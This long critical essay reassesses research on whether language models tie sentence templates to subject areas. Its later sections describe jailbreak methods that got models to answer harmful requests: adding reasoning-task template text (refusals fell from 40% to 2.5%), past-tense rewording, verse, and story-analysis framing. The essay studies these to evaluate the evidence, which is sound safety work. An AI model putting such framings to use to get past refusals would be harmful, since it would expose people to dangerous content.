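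From the 13B instruct model's results, Shaib and colleagues also suggest that it may rely more on syntax when the meaning is less clear. When the domain changed, the model's score fell by 37 points on antonym prompts and 51 on synonym prompts. These results seem to be evidence for the opposite, because replacing the template should have lowered the score more on antonym prompts if the model had relied more on the template there. In the other five models, the two drops differ by at most seven points, so the 13B result may not need a special explanation.

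The disfluent prompts are harder to reconcile with the theory. They have exactly the same sequence of word classes as the training prompts, but the instruct models completed only 13% to 24% of them correctly. By these figures, the models usually got nonsense prompts wrong, although Zewe wrote in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often still gave the correct answer when the question was complete nonsense. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" also differs in form from the training prompts, which are statements to complete.

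The correct template gave no advantage, which is more informative than the low scores. In five of the six models, accuracy on disfluent prompts was slightly higher with another relation's template than with the correct one, and in the 7B base model it was 0.28 with either. If a sequence of tags alone could indicate that the answer should be a country, the correct template should have helped at least a little.

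The researchers also define reliance with a formula, but it barely reflects the disfluent result. For each domain, they add the average probability of the correct object on prompts that keep the meaning (exact and synonym) to the average on prompts that break it (antonym and disfluent). A model may be relying on templates if it does well on the first group and its total falls a long way across domains. If we use accuracies in place of probabilities, the 13B instruct model's total is 0.935 + 0.53 = 1.465 in-domain and 0.41 + 0.40 = 0.81 across domains, a gap of 0.655. Exact and synonym prompts contribute 0.525 of this and antonym prompts 0.185, while disfluent prompts subtract 0.055. A model can therefore show a large gap even if nonsense with the correct grammar has no effect on it. The researchers call these conditions necessary but do not claim they are sufficient. For their later tests,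 they also expect a model that relies on templates to score well on both antonym and disfluent prompts, but the models they had trained to have the fault score well on only one of the two.

Shaib and colleagues read the low scores as a sign that models do separate meaning from structure in disfluent sentences, and that they may have adapted too closely to well-formed ones. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to recognize a frame of common words rather than anything as abstract as a sequence of word classes. Such a model would do well on antonyms and badly on nonsense, because the sample antonym keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the exact version, whereas the disfluent sentence keeps only "to". Alternatively, the nonsense may have stopped the model from treating the prompt as a request for a fact. Given "Ontario becomes existential pancakes during", for which the right answer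 was Toronto, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct produced "the Ottawa River". If that happened often, the disfluent prompts would reveal little about whether the model relies on templates.

### Overriding meaning or filling a gap

The neutral wording raises a more basic doubt, though this is an interpretation of the design that the researchers did not test. "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could end in France, the Seine or fashion, because nothing in the wording indicates that the answer should be a country. A person would know to choose a country only if they had noticed that, in this dataset, sentences with this structure always end in one.

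Someone who has learned this can tell from the template which relation is meant. Using the template this way isn't a mistake, because the words never specified the relation. A cross-domain prompt then puts Paris into the sentence pattern whose answer has always been a genre. The researchers still score "France" as the correct answer, although the words don't specify a country any more than a genre. On this view, the structure supplied information missing from the prompt's meaning rather than overriding that meaning, and the researchers then chose a template that indicated the wrong relation.

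Unlike the neutral templates, the usual LAMA prompts name the relation in words. *BEAR* (2024) gives the example "[X] is the capital of [Y]". Suppose a model had learned to associate one sentence structure with genre and was then given a sentence with that structure that plainly asked for a capital. If it answered with a genre, it would have followed grammar over meaning. The experiment with Spanish code and English prose tested this kind of conflict, since every test passage contained both features and they indicated different answers. In the experiment with neutral templates, only one of the two cues was ever informative about the relation.

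It is also unclear how well a model could do on the cross-domain prompts if it ignored grammar. The training set has about 2.1 examples per subject. If a subject had two examples that stated different facts, a model that knew both and chose between them at random would be right half the time, which is not far from the cross-domain scores of 0.40 to 0.51 in the exact setting. This is only a rough guide, because some examples repeat a fact and the researchers give no baseline of this kind. Still, part of the fall from 0.93 may reflect the loss of grammar as a useful clue, without which even a model that read the prompt carefully would have to guess.

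A template may have revealed the likely answer as well as the relation. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports that "Jazz" is the answer to over 70% of LAMA's genre facts, and *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) notes that more than half of the answers about native language are French. If Shaib and colleagues' sample kept this imbalance, a model that recognized the genre template could answer "jazz" every time and score well without having learned anything about the musician. Older models behaved somewhat like this with no special training. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found that, for most relations, hiding the subject of a LAMA prompt hardly changed the model's spread of likely answers. The paper calls this "guided guessing", meaning that the prompt determines the range of answers and the subject has only a moderate influence. Those prompts named their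 relations, so their wording guided the model, but the result shows how strongly a sentence can steer a model towards its usual answers whatever the subject is.

The wrong answers could help to decide between the two readings. A model that infers the relation from the template should make errors that match the template, such as naming a genre when the template belongs to genre. The paper prints a random sample of seven errors from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. In the clearest one, the model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain", and the template was the one for saying what sort of thing the subject is. But the sentence ended "with its corresponding", which makes a word like "province" likely whatever the model learned from its grammar. In another, the model completed the statement about the United Kingdom's "fundamental association" with "England", a sensible ending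 that the researchers marked wrong because they expected "London". Four of the seven prompts were disfluent, and the answers to templates for occupation and continent included "a white light" and "days of its passage", which are not occupations or continents. Seven errors are too few to settle the question, but a count of all the errors by type would be informative.

Shaib and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about wording. They needed neutral sentences to isolate the effect they were looking for. If the sentences had named their relations, the models could have relied on those words, and a null result would have shown only that the words were easier to use. The objection also doesn't account for the meaning of the subject, which limits the relations that can apply. An Iranian county has no occupation, and Paris has no genre. A model that gave proper weight to the subject would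 reject the template's usual relation in such cases and use one that could apply.

The paraphrase results support this reply. A cross-domain paraphrase still uses a sentence from the wrong relation, but no longer has the template from training. All six models did better on these paraphrases than on cross-domain exact prompts, by between 2 and 18 points. So in some cases the model produced the right object when the structure was unfamiliar, but not when it had learned to associate the structure with something else. The missing clue can't explain that difference, because neither prompt contains it. The misleading template seems to have hurt performance more than just lacking a helpful one would. However, a paraphrase also changes some of the words, and for the 1B instruct model the difference is only two points.

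The effect is therefore real but smaller than the fall from 0.93 to 0.42 suggests. It took about 16,200 updates on data in which every relation had exactly one template. Developers usually train chatbots on instructions that state the task.

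## Do released models show the same reliance?

Shaib and colleagues put together the training data for their fine-tuned models, so they knew which template went with which relation. Outsiders rarely have that information about a commercial chatbot, so the researchers designed a benchmark that uses a model's answers to infer which templates it associates with which material. They ran it on OLMo-2-7B, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

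### Sorting prompts by the model's answers

The procedure starts with a set of templates, which the researchers took from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data whose makers inserted examples from existing datasets into a fixed list of wordings. Where no such list exists, the researchers suggest using software to find the most frequent part-of-speech sequences. The FlanV2 templates are complete wordings, so two of them can differ in vocabulary as well as grammar.

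The researchers then pair every example with every template, so 100 tweets and five templates give 500 exact prompts. They also write a synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase version of each template, which adds 2,000 prompts.

The model answers the exact prompts first. A template counts as in-domain for an example if the model gets the example right with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. Suppose there are five templates for asking about Paris, and the model answers "France" with templates 1, 2 and 4. Those three are in-domain for Paris, while 3 and 5 are cross-domain. The researchers drop any example that the model gets right with every template, since it has no cross-domain templates to compare. They then compare the model's accuracy on the other four versions of the in-domain and cross-domain prompts.

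For released models, "in-domain" means only that the model answered correctly. In the fine-tuning experiment, it meant that the training data had used the template for that relation. The researchers can't see the released models' training history, so they use success as a substitute, assuming that a model does well with templates it has learned to associate with the material. But a model can succeed or fail for other reasons. The rule also doesn't require the two groups of templates to come from different subjects, so two ways of asking about the mood of the same tweet can end up in opposite groups.

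### What each kind of model should look like

The researchers describe the pattern of scores they would expect from several kinds of model.

| Profile | In-domain accuracy | Cross-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
| Memorized entities (such as Paris with France) | High in every setting | The same |
| Memorized prompts | High on exact only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
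| Word-domain correlation | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low in every setting |
| Syntactic-domain correlation | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Much lower |

Another profile describes a model that has not learned the task at all. A model with a word-domain correlation has learned that certain words go with a subject area, and it fails when antonyms or random words replace them. A model that relies on syntax instead should do nearly as well after these replacements, as long as the sequence of word classes stays the same. The antonym and disfluent settings therefore distinguish these last two profiles.

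The researchers set no numerical threshold for "high" or "low", so deciding which profile a model fits is partly a matter of judgement.

### Results on tweets and sentence pairs

The main results cover two tasks. In Sentiment140, the model labels a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. In E-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A response counts as correct if it contains the right label, and random guessing would score about 0.33. Each cell below gives in-domain accuracy followed by cross-domain accuracy.

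| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Sentiment140 | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Sentiment140 | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
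| OLMo-2-7B, E-SNLI | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, E-SNLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, E-SNLI | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, E-SNLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |

Shaib and colleagues emphasize the drops in the synonym column and conclude that large, fully trained models rely on the correlation. They make an exception for Llama-4-Maverick, whose E-SNLI scores hardly change between the two groups, and suggest that it has memorized entities instead.

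The scores don't fit the profiles very well. OLMo-2-7B should be the clearest case, because it is the only one of the four models that the researchers could confirm had trained on both tasks. A model that relies on syntax should do well on in-domain disfluent prompts, but OLMo scored 0.15 on those for Sentiment140, which is below the score for guessing and suggests that it often gave no label. Llama-4-Maverick did better on nonsense than on synonyms in Sentiment140, and GPT-4o did the same in E-SNLI, scoring 0.89 on nonsense and 0.44 on synonyms. The nonsense and synonym prompts share a template, so the template can't explain the difference. GPT-4o may have answered the sensible E-SNLI prompts with explanations that never used the exact label, which the scoring would count as errors.

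The samples also seem to be small. The paper gives no counts, but Llama-4-Maverick's Sentiment140 scores are all multiples of one sixth in-domain and one ninth cross-domain, after rounding. The smallest samples that fit are therefore 6 and 9 prompts. The same reasoning gives 8 and 9 for GPT-4o-mini, and 16 and 14 for GPT-4o. Larger multiples of these numbers would fit too. If the smallest are right, GPT-4o's fall from 0.69 to 0.36 is from 11 correct out of 16 to 5 out of 14. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that unusual would arise by chance about 14% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini's larger fall, from 8 out of 8 to 4 out of 9, the figure is about 3%.

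### How sorting can create a gap

The sorting itself has a problem that more data would not solve. Suppose a model has no association between syntax and domain, and we test it on 1,000 pairings of a tweet with a template. It gets 90% right on the half that are easy and 30% right on the half that are hard, perhaps because the tweet is sarcastic or the question is awkward. Rewording a prompt with synonyms doesn't change how hard the prompt is.

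On the exact prompts, the model gets 450 of the easy pairings and 150 of the hard ones right. The benchmark calls these 600 in-domain. The other 400, which it calls cross-domain, consist of 50 easy pairings and 350 hard ones. Now the model answers the synonym versions:

- In-domain: (0.9 × 450 + 0.3 × 150) / 600 = 0.75
- Cross-domain: (0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 350) / 400 = 0.375

Accuracy falls by 0.375 even for a model that doesn't use templates, because the sorting puts most of the easy prompts in one group and most of the hard ones in the other. The actual falls on Sentiment140 were 0.37 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.33 for GPT-4o.

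Dropping the examples that a model always gets right may reduce this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose difficulty depends on the tweet, and each tweet has five templates. The model then gets all five right for 59% of the easy tweets, and those tweets drop out. In-domain synonym accuracy falls to about 0.61, while cross-domain accuracy stays at 0.375. If difficulty instead depends on the pairing of tweet and template, the expected gap doesn't shrink.

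This argument shows that the synonym scores can't distinguish a model that relies on syntax from one that finds some questions harder than others, but it doesn't show that difficulty caused the falls in the table. The paper doesn't discuss this problem, although it is close to the circularity Çıtak mentioned in his news report. The fine-tuning experiment avoided it because the researchers decided which templates were in-domain before testing anything.

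### What the broken prompts add

The antonym and disfluent settings are better evidence because a model that follows meaning shouldn't do well on them in either group. Sorting by difficulty can make a sensible prompt look easy, but it shouldn't make a model give the original answer to a prompt that no longer has the original meaning. High in-domain scores and much lower cross-domain scores on these prompts would therefore be harder to explain without reliance on syntax.

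The results are mixed. Averaged over the eight rows of the table, accuracy falls cross-domain by 0.25 in the synonym setting, 0.18 in the antonym setting and 0.05 in the disfluent setting. All three settings keep the template, so we would expect similar drops if the template were responsible, though these averages give tiny samples the same weight as larger ones. For GPT-4o-mini on Sentiment140, accuracy on disfluent prompts was higher cross-domain.

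The antonym prompts don't completely escape the selection problem either. One printed example shows a tweet about watching the film *Serendipity* on video and asks which of the three labels would *not* describe its attitude. The expected answer is still "positive", and GPT-4o-mini gave it. A model that understood the "not" would choose "negative" or "neutral" and be marked wrong, so it could score close to zero. A model that ignored the "not" would do well on cheerful tweets and badly on ambiguous ones, just as it did on the exact prompts. The gap between the groups could then reappear even if grammar played no part.

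High scores on disfluent prompts have a similar explanation. A model can work out the task from the tweet and the labels even when the instruction is nonsense. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes short prompts, about as unrelated to the task as random text, that matched and sometimes beat carefully optimized instructions on tests of mathematics, medicine and reasoning. Removing parts of these prompts lowered accuracy, so they were not interchangeable with any random text. Still, their success suggests that a good score under an irrelevant instruction needn't mean the model recognized the instruction's grammar.

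Models may also repair damaged text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes tests in which researchers deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the", scrambled their letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer choices unchanged. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting and replacing words reduced it most, and scrambling letters reduced it less. A model that recovers the intended question from the remaining text is using meaning.

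It is also hard to be sure that a sentence means nothing. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) reexamined sentences that earlier studies had classed as nonsensical or impossible, and human judges found possible meanings for many of them. When two language models invented contexts for the sentences, they made more sense in 73% and 76% of cases. A disfluent prompt like "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may have no possible meaning, but we can't assume that every string of random words is meaningless.

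### A clue in the paraphrases

The paraphrase results offer another way to separate syntax from difficulty, though Shaib and colleagues don't use them for this. If an example is simply hard, it should stay hard when paraphrased, and the gap between the groups should be about as large as for synonyms. If the gap comes from the template, it should shrink when paraphrasing removes the template.

Accuracy usually falls less for paraphrases than for synonyms. Besides the two main tasks, the researchers tested OLMo-2-7B and the two GPT models on Newsroom, which asks for summaries of news articles, and on Sensemaking, a common-sense task. Across the four tasks, there were eleven comparisons for these models in which paraphrase accuracy wasn't zero throughout. The fall was larger for synonyms in ten of them, although for OLMo on Sentiment140 the difference was only 0.37 against 0.35.

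This modestly supports the researchers' account, but other explanations are possible. Synonym prompts also share more words with the exact prompts than paraphrases do, so vocabulary could produce the same pattern. And if a question was difficult because of its particular phrasing, a paraphrase might remove the difficulty.

The closest match to the syntactic-domain profile is GPT-4o on Newsroom. A summary counted as correct if its ROUGE-2 score, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words it shares with a reference summary, was above a cut-off placed at a natural gap in the scores. From in-domain to cross-domain templates, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.38 on synonyms, from 0.63 to 0.25 on antonyms and from 0.52 to 0.25 on nonsense. The model therefore did fairly well on broken prompts when the template was in-domain. Paraphrasing, which changes the template, removed most of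 the gap, with accuracy falling only from 0.70 to 0.62. However, the cross-domain scores could come from as few as eight prompts, and GPT-4o-mini's antonym accuracy on the same task rose from 0.47 to 0.70.

On Sensemaking, GPT-4o-mini came closer to what the theory predicts. Its scores fell from 0.78 to 0.57 on synonyms, 0.72 to 0.48 on antonyms and 0.78 to 0.46 on nonsense, compared with 0.56 to 0.45 on paraphrases. This time GPT-4o was the exception, with antonym scores that barely differed (0.67 and 0.68). OLMo-2-7B had the largest fall on nonsense in any of the results, from 0.42 to 0.09, but it got no paraphrases right in either group. So some combinations of model and task look much as the theory predicts, but no model does so consistently.

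### What later work has tested

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 "speculative" because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. A model that wasn't trained on these templates paired with these tasks can't have learned the correlation between them. They also left out reasoning models, which might detect that a question makes no sense, or might be better at inferring the intended task and so score higher on nonsense questions.

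A search up to October 2026 found no published rerun of the benchmark on newer models, though the search was not exhaustive. The benchmark's known results therefore come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and are weak evidence about current frontier models. Several later studies vary grammar in other ways.

In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) gave mathematics word problems to five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each problem a model got wrong, they found one with a similar grammatical structure that it had got right, then had a language model rewrite the failed problem to match that structure. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-7B's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 46.0% and Qwen-7B's from 84.5% to 88.9%. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar structure had caused many of the errors.

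That design has its own selection problem. Williamson and colleagues retried only the failures and added any new successes to the original score, so accuracy could only rise. The model might have solved some of the failed problems after any rewording, and it might have failed some that it had originally solved if those had been reworded too. The rewriting may also have made the problems easier. In one case, it removed distracting detail as well as changing the grammar. The original story begins with a boy spending time at the beach, while the rewritten version goes straight to a sandcastle with four levels, each half the area of the one before.

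*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) audits whether models, including reasoning models, answer ethical questions consistently when the grammatical framing changes. It compares versions with and without reasoning from the same families, including Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers caution that these versions may also differ in training data or design, so reasoning alone might not explain any difference between them. The audit measures how stable a model's judgements are, but a model could change its answer after a negation without having used grammar to identify the question's subject.

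The closest later test is *Mood Matters* by Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), who cite the NeurIPS paper but measure refusals instead of accuracy. They rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and passive sentences, while trying to keep the meaning the same. They tried each prompt ten times on each of 16 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. For every model, at least one form produced more harmful answers than the commands did. The most effective form raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and in three families the larger version showed the bigger increase.

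Klerings and colleagues chose the grammatical forms in advance, so the models' answers didn't determine the groups being compared. This makes their results stronger evidence that grammar affects what released models do. But they varied broad features such as mood, tense and voice, not exact sequences of part-of-speech tags, and they didn't use templates from another subject. A model could refuse commands more readily than questions without associating either form with a domain.

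## Does sentence structure explain why some harmful requests get answered?

Models learn to refuse from training examples, which cover only some kinds of prompt. OLMo-2's instruction-tuning data includes part of WildJailbreak, a collection in which the intended response to a harmful request is a refusal. The data also includes chain-of-thought problems, which ask the model to write out its reasoning, and none of the responses to these are refusals. A model could therefore learn to always answer prompts with the grammar of a reasoning problem. An attacker might then avoid a refusal by adding a sentence with that grammar to a harmful request.

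Shaib and colleagues tested this idea in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. In their main test, they left each harmful request unchanged and added text from a harmless task, so the model could still respond to the request's own grammar. Klerings and colleagues later rewrote harmful requests themselves in other grammatical forms.

The researchers began with a request for guidance on how to "bomb" a job interview, meaning to do badly in it. The training data gives a refusal as the right response because, according to the researchers, the request is benign but deceptive. The grammar of its opening words appears 87 times in the WildJailbreak data, and the grammar of the reasoning instruction they chose appears 54 times in the chain-of-thought data. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused the request when they reworded its opening but kept the grammar. It answered when they used the reasoning instruction, in the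 original words or with synonyms, but refused when they used antonyms. GPT-4o-mini also answered with the original words and with synonyms. The paper's abstract lists GPT-4o among the models whose refusals the method bypassed, but the case study covers GPT-4o-mini instead, and describes only its answer to this fairly harmless request.

### A test with 1,000 requests

In a larger test, the researchers drew 1,000 harmful requests at random from WildJailbreak and counted how many OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused. They then placed template text from a reasoning or mathematics task before or after each request, using the same five versions of the text as in their other experiments. The table gives the refusal rates.

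| Added text | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

In the best-known result, the model's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5% (25 of 1,000 requests) when the exact reasoning text came first.

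The other rows show how much of this fall could be due to grammar. If the model were responding to part-of-speech tags, refusals would be about equally rare for the four versions that share a template and would stay near 40% for the paraphrase. But the rates for those four ranged from 2.5% to 35.7%. Replacing the main words with synonyms undid nearly all of the fall, making refusals about as common as with the paraphrase, at 34.9%.

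When the reasoning text came after the request, grammar was an even weaker predictor of refusals. The synonym, antonym and disfluent versions had an average refusal rate of 39.7%, almost exactly the rate with no added text. The paraphrase, which doesn't have the template, lowered refusals to 27.1%.

The best evidence for a structural effect is that the antonym and disfluent versions of the instruction, when placed before the request, each roughly halved the refusal rate without keeping the original meaning. A model that responded to grammar alone might behave like this. But the synonym version had a weaker effect, when such a model should have responded to it at least as strongly, and the disfluent version raised refusals to 54.9% when placed after the request.

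One way to measure the role of grammar is by how much of the 37.5-point fall remains when words are replaced. About a tenth remains with synonyms, and about half with antonyms or nonsense.

The mathematics results are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. People rarely have reason to refuse a mathematics problem, so a mathematics template should also make the model less likely to refuse. Yet refusals rose in eight of the ten conditions, and nearly doubled when the paraphrase came after the request. Shaib and colleagues say that the chain-of-thought data has no refusals, but they don't explicitly say the same of the mathematics data, which may contain some. The model may also have replied to some prompts by saying that they contained no problem to solve, and those replies could have been counted as refusals.

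The paper's summary obscures the rise in refusals. The text says first that mathematics templates reduced refusals, though less severely, and then that refusals fell only for synonyms and antonyms. The bottom row of the table should give the largest change in each column, but it marks the mathematics columns as falls of 8.2 and 25.3 points when both were rises. Those figures are also for the exact version. The largest changes were a fall of 21.0 points with antonyms before the request and a rise of 38.6 points with the paraphrase after it.

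It is also unclear where the templates came from. The table's caption lists two datasets from the earlier benchmark as sources: Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, for the reasoning templates, and E-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, for the mathematics templates. The source matters because the hypothesis depends on whether a template came from data without refusals.

### Other explanations for the fall

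The simplest explanation for the 2.5% refusal rate is that OLMo had memorized the words. FlanV2, the source of the templates, reuses its wordings, so the training data would have included the same instruction many times, each time followed by an answer. The difference between 2.5% for the exact text and 35.7% for synonyms closely resembles the pattern the researchers describe for a memorized prompt. Memorization of the whole instruction can't explain why antonyms and nonsense also lowered refusals, although the model might have responded to fragments that the rewording left unchanged.

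The reasoning instruction also changes the task by giving the model an exercise to do with the harmful request. The model seems to have been doing that exercise, since several of the responses printed in the paper open by restating the request as a question or announcing a line of reasoning.

Other experiments have found that the task around a piece of text affects refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) put identical content into twelve task frames, from drafting a message to picking out keywords or shuffling words, and found that refusals depended on the frame. *DeflectBench* (2026) found a similar effect in more recent commercial models, using requests to write fallacious arguments. When the request was direct, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 37.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 32.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 never refused. A "coach" framing nearly eliminated refusals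 in the first two, whereas the claim under discussion made little difference. Under that framing, the models labelled the fallacy in about 90% or more of their answers, so they weren't simply producing what they had refused before.

A change of task doesn't explain all the OLMo results either. The synonym version and the paraphrase contain the same exercise as the original, so they should have lowered refusals about as much, unless the rewording was too awkward for the model to recognize the exercise.

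A third possibility is that any extra text distracts a model from the harmful part of a prompt. The mathematics results rule out the simple form of this explanation, because most of the mathematics text raised refusal rates. But refusal rates might be so unstable that extra text can raise or lower them a lot, and the reasoning instruction may just have happened to lower them. The rates in the table range from 2.5% to 78.5%. The researchers report no comparison with an ordinary unrelated sentence, or with nonsense that has a different grammar, so it is unclear how much of the drop in refusals with nonsense was due to its part-of-speech tags.

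The test requests come from WildJailbreak, which was in OLMo's training data, so the model may already have been trained to refuse some of them. Adding text to one of those requests makes it less like the version in the training data, which could weaken the refusal regardless of the added text's grammar.

No single explanation accounts for every row. The particular wording is the most likely cause of most of the fall to 2.5%, given the gap between the exact text and its synonyms. Grammar may have contributed to the effects of the antonyms and the nonsense, but the test can't separate its influence from that of the added words.

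### What a missing refusal means

Without an added template, OLMo refused only 40% of the 1,000 requests, so the result may not carry over to a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests. WildJailbreak includes both plainly worded requests and ones that already use a jailbreak, and Shaib and colleagues don't say how many of each were in their sample.

The paper also doesn't explain how responses were classified as refusals. This could affect the result, because a model doing a reasoning exercise may decline in unusual words, or begin the exercise and then give nothing useful. The paper prints examples of harmful content the templates produced, but at least one is mostly safety advice.

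Even a full answer may be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how accurate a model's answers are after a jailbreak has worked. Judging a dangerous answer takes an expert, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare it with. The researchers avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then using eight different jailbreaks to get answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

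jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so a jailbreak doesn't get a higher tax just because it often fails.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. One jailbreak, which uses a second model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, reduced the accuracy of Llama's answers by about 91%, to about 8%. Other methods, including one that shows the model many example dialogues, barely reduced accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear connection between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how accurate the answers were, and larger models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

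They also tested refusals trained by a commercial developer. They reworded mathematics problems to mention things such as bombs until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them. To make sure that odd subject matter didn't itself make the problems harder, they wrote matching problems about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model could solve. With two of the jailbreaks, the model answered more than 99% of the refused problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

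Nobody has published a measurement of the jailbreak tax for the syntactic templates. The tax could be small, because the original request stays intact, or large, because the reasoning instruction gives the model a second task. Shaib and colleagues mention the tax and respond by pointing to the examples in their paper. Those examples show that the method can produce harmful content, but the researchers selected them, so they don't show how often it does or whether the content is accurate.

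### Tense and verse

Other changes to the form of a request also affect refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that models of the time were more likely to answer harmful requests phrased in the past tense.

Tense is partly a matter of syntax, and spaCy gives the past and base forms of a verb different tags. But changing the tense also changes what the person is asking. A question about how people once did something can pass for a question about history, and a model could reasonably treat it more leniently. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the main cause is that the refusal examples used in training didn't resemble past-tense requests, and they found that further training on such requests could teach a model to refuse them. They don't suggest that models link the past tense with a harmless subject.

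Andriushchenko and Flammarion also observed that refusal training carries over better between languages than between tenses. They suggest that a model represents the same idea in similar ways across languages but has to keep past and present distinct. Translation usually changes the order of words and their parts of speech much more than a change of tense does, so if a model's refusals depended mainly on part-of-speech sequences, we would expect translation to weaken them more. The comparison isn't perfect, because other researchers have got past refusals by using languages for which models have little training text.

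*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting 1,200 harmful prompts as verse raised the average share of unsafe responses across 25 models from 8% to 43%.

When requests were written in verse instead of prose, the share of unsafe responses rose by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models but by only 3 for Anthropic's. It fell slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, so "universal" is too strong a word for the effect. A model's developer predicted the result better than its size did, which suggests that the details of refusal training matter a great deal. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

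Bisconti and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to poetic form, but they acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of figurative language, metre, unusual vocabulary and narrative. Outsiders can't separate these effects using the original poems, because the researchers withheld the poems for security reasons. Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, said they should release their data.

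Some of the same researchers later studied which features of verse matter. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts with the same intent. They removed one device at a time from poems that had produced unsafe answers, and added one at a time to prose that hadn't. The devices included inverted word order and other syntactic features, as well as rhyme, metre, sound patterns and imagery. No single device was necessary or sufficient for an unsafe answer, and changing one device altered the outcome in about 16% of cases on average.

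Sorokoletova and colleagues found that adding rhyme turned 7 of the 30 prose refusals into unsafe answers. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced some of the words that usually trigger a refusal, and they found that this substitution, rather than the rhyme itself, was responsible in those seven cases. In a separate test, they moved the harmful vocabulary from the prose into the poems, which changed the model's responses. They conclude that verse works by accumulating irregularities while also avoiding the words models learned to refuse. The sample is small, and poetic devices are hard to separate, but nothing in the results suggests that syntax has a special role.

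Vocabulary doesn't fully explain which requests get refused either. In one experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), removing alarming words from harmful requests left the refusal rate at 100%.

The effect extends beyond verse. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that requests framed as the analysis of a story succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models. Bisconti, quoted in The Indian Express, said that poetry was only one example and that nearly any style would work. If he is right, the explanation can't depend on a particular sequence of adverbs and verbs. The studies of tense and verse are good evidence that refusals depend on how people phrase a request, but they don't show that a model has linked a syntactic template with a domain where refusals never occur.

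### Broader accounts of refusal failures

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed a more general explanation called mismatched generalization. A model learns from pretraining to understand requests in many forms, but refusal training uses far fewer examples. The model can therefore understand and answer a harmful request that is too different from those examples for it to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this problem as safety training fitting too closely to the patterns in its examples.

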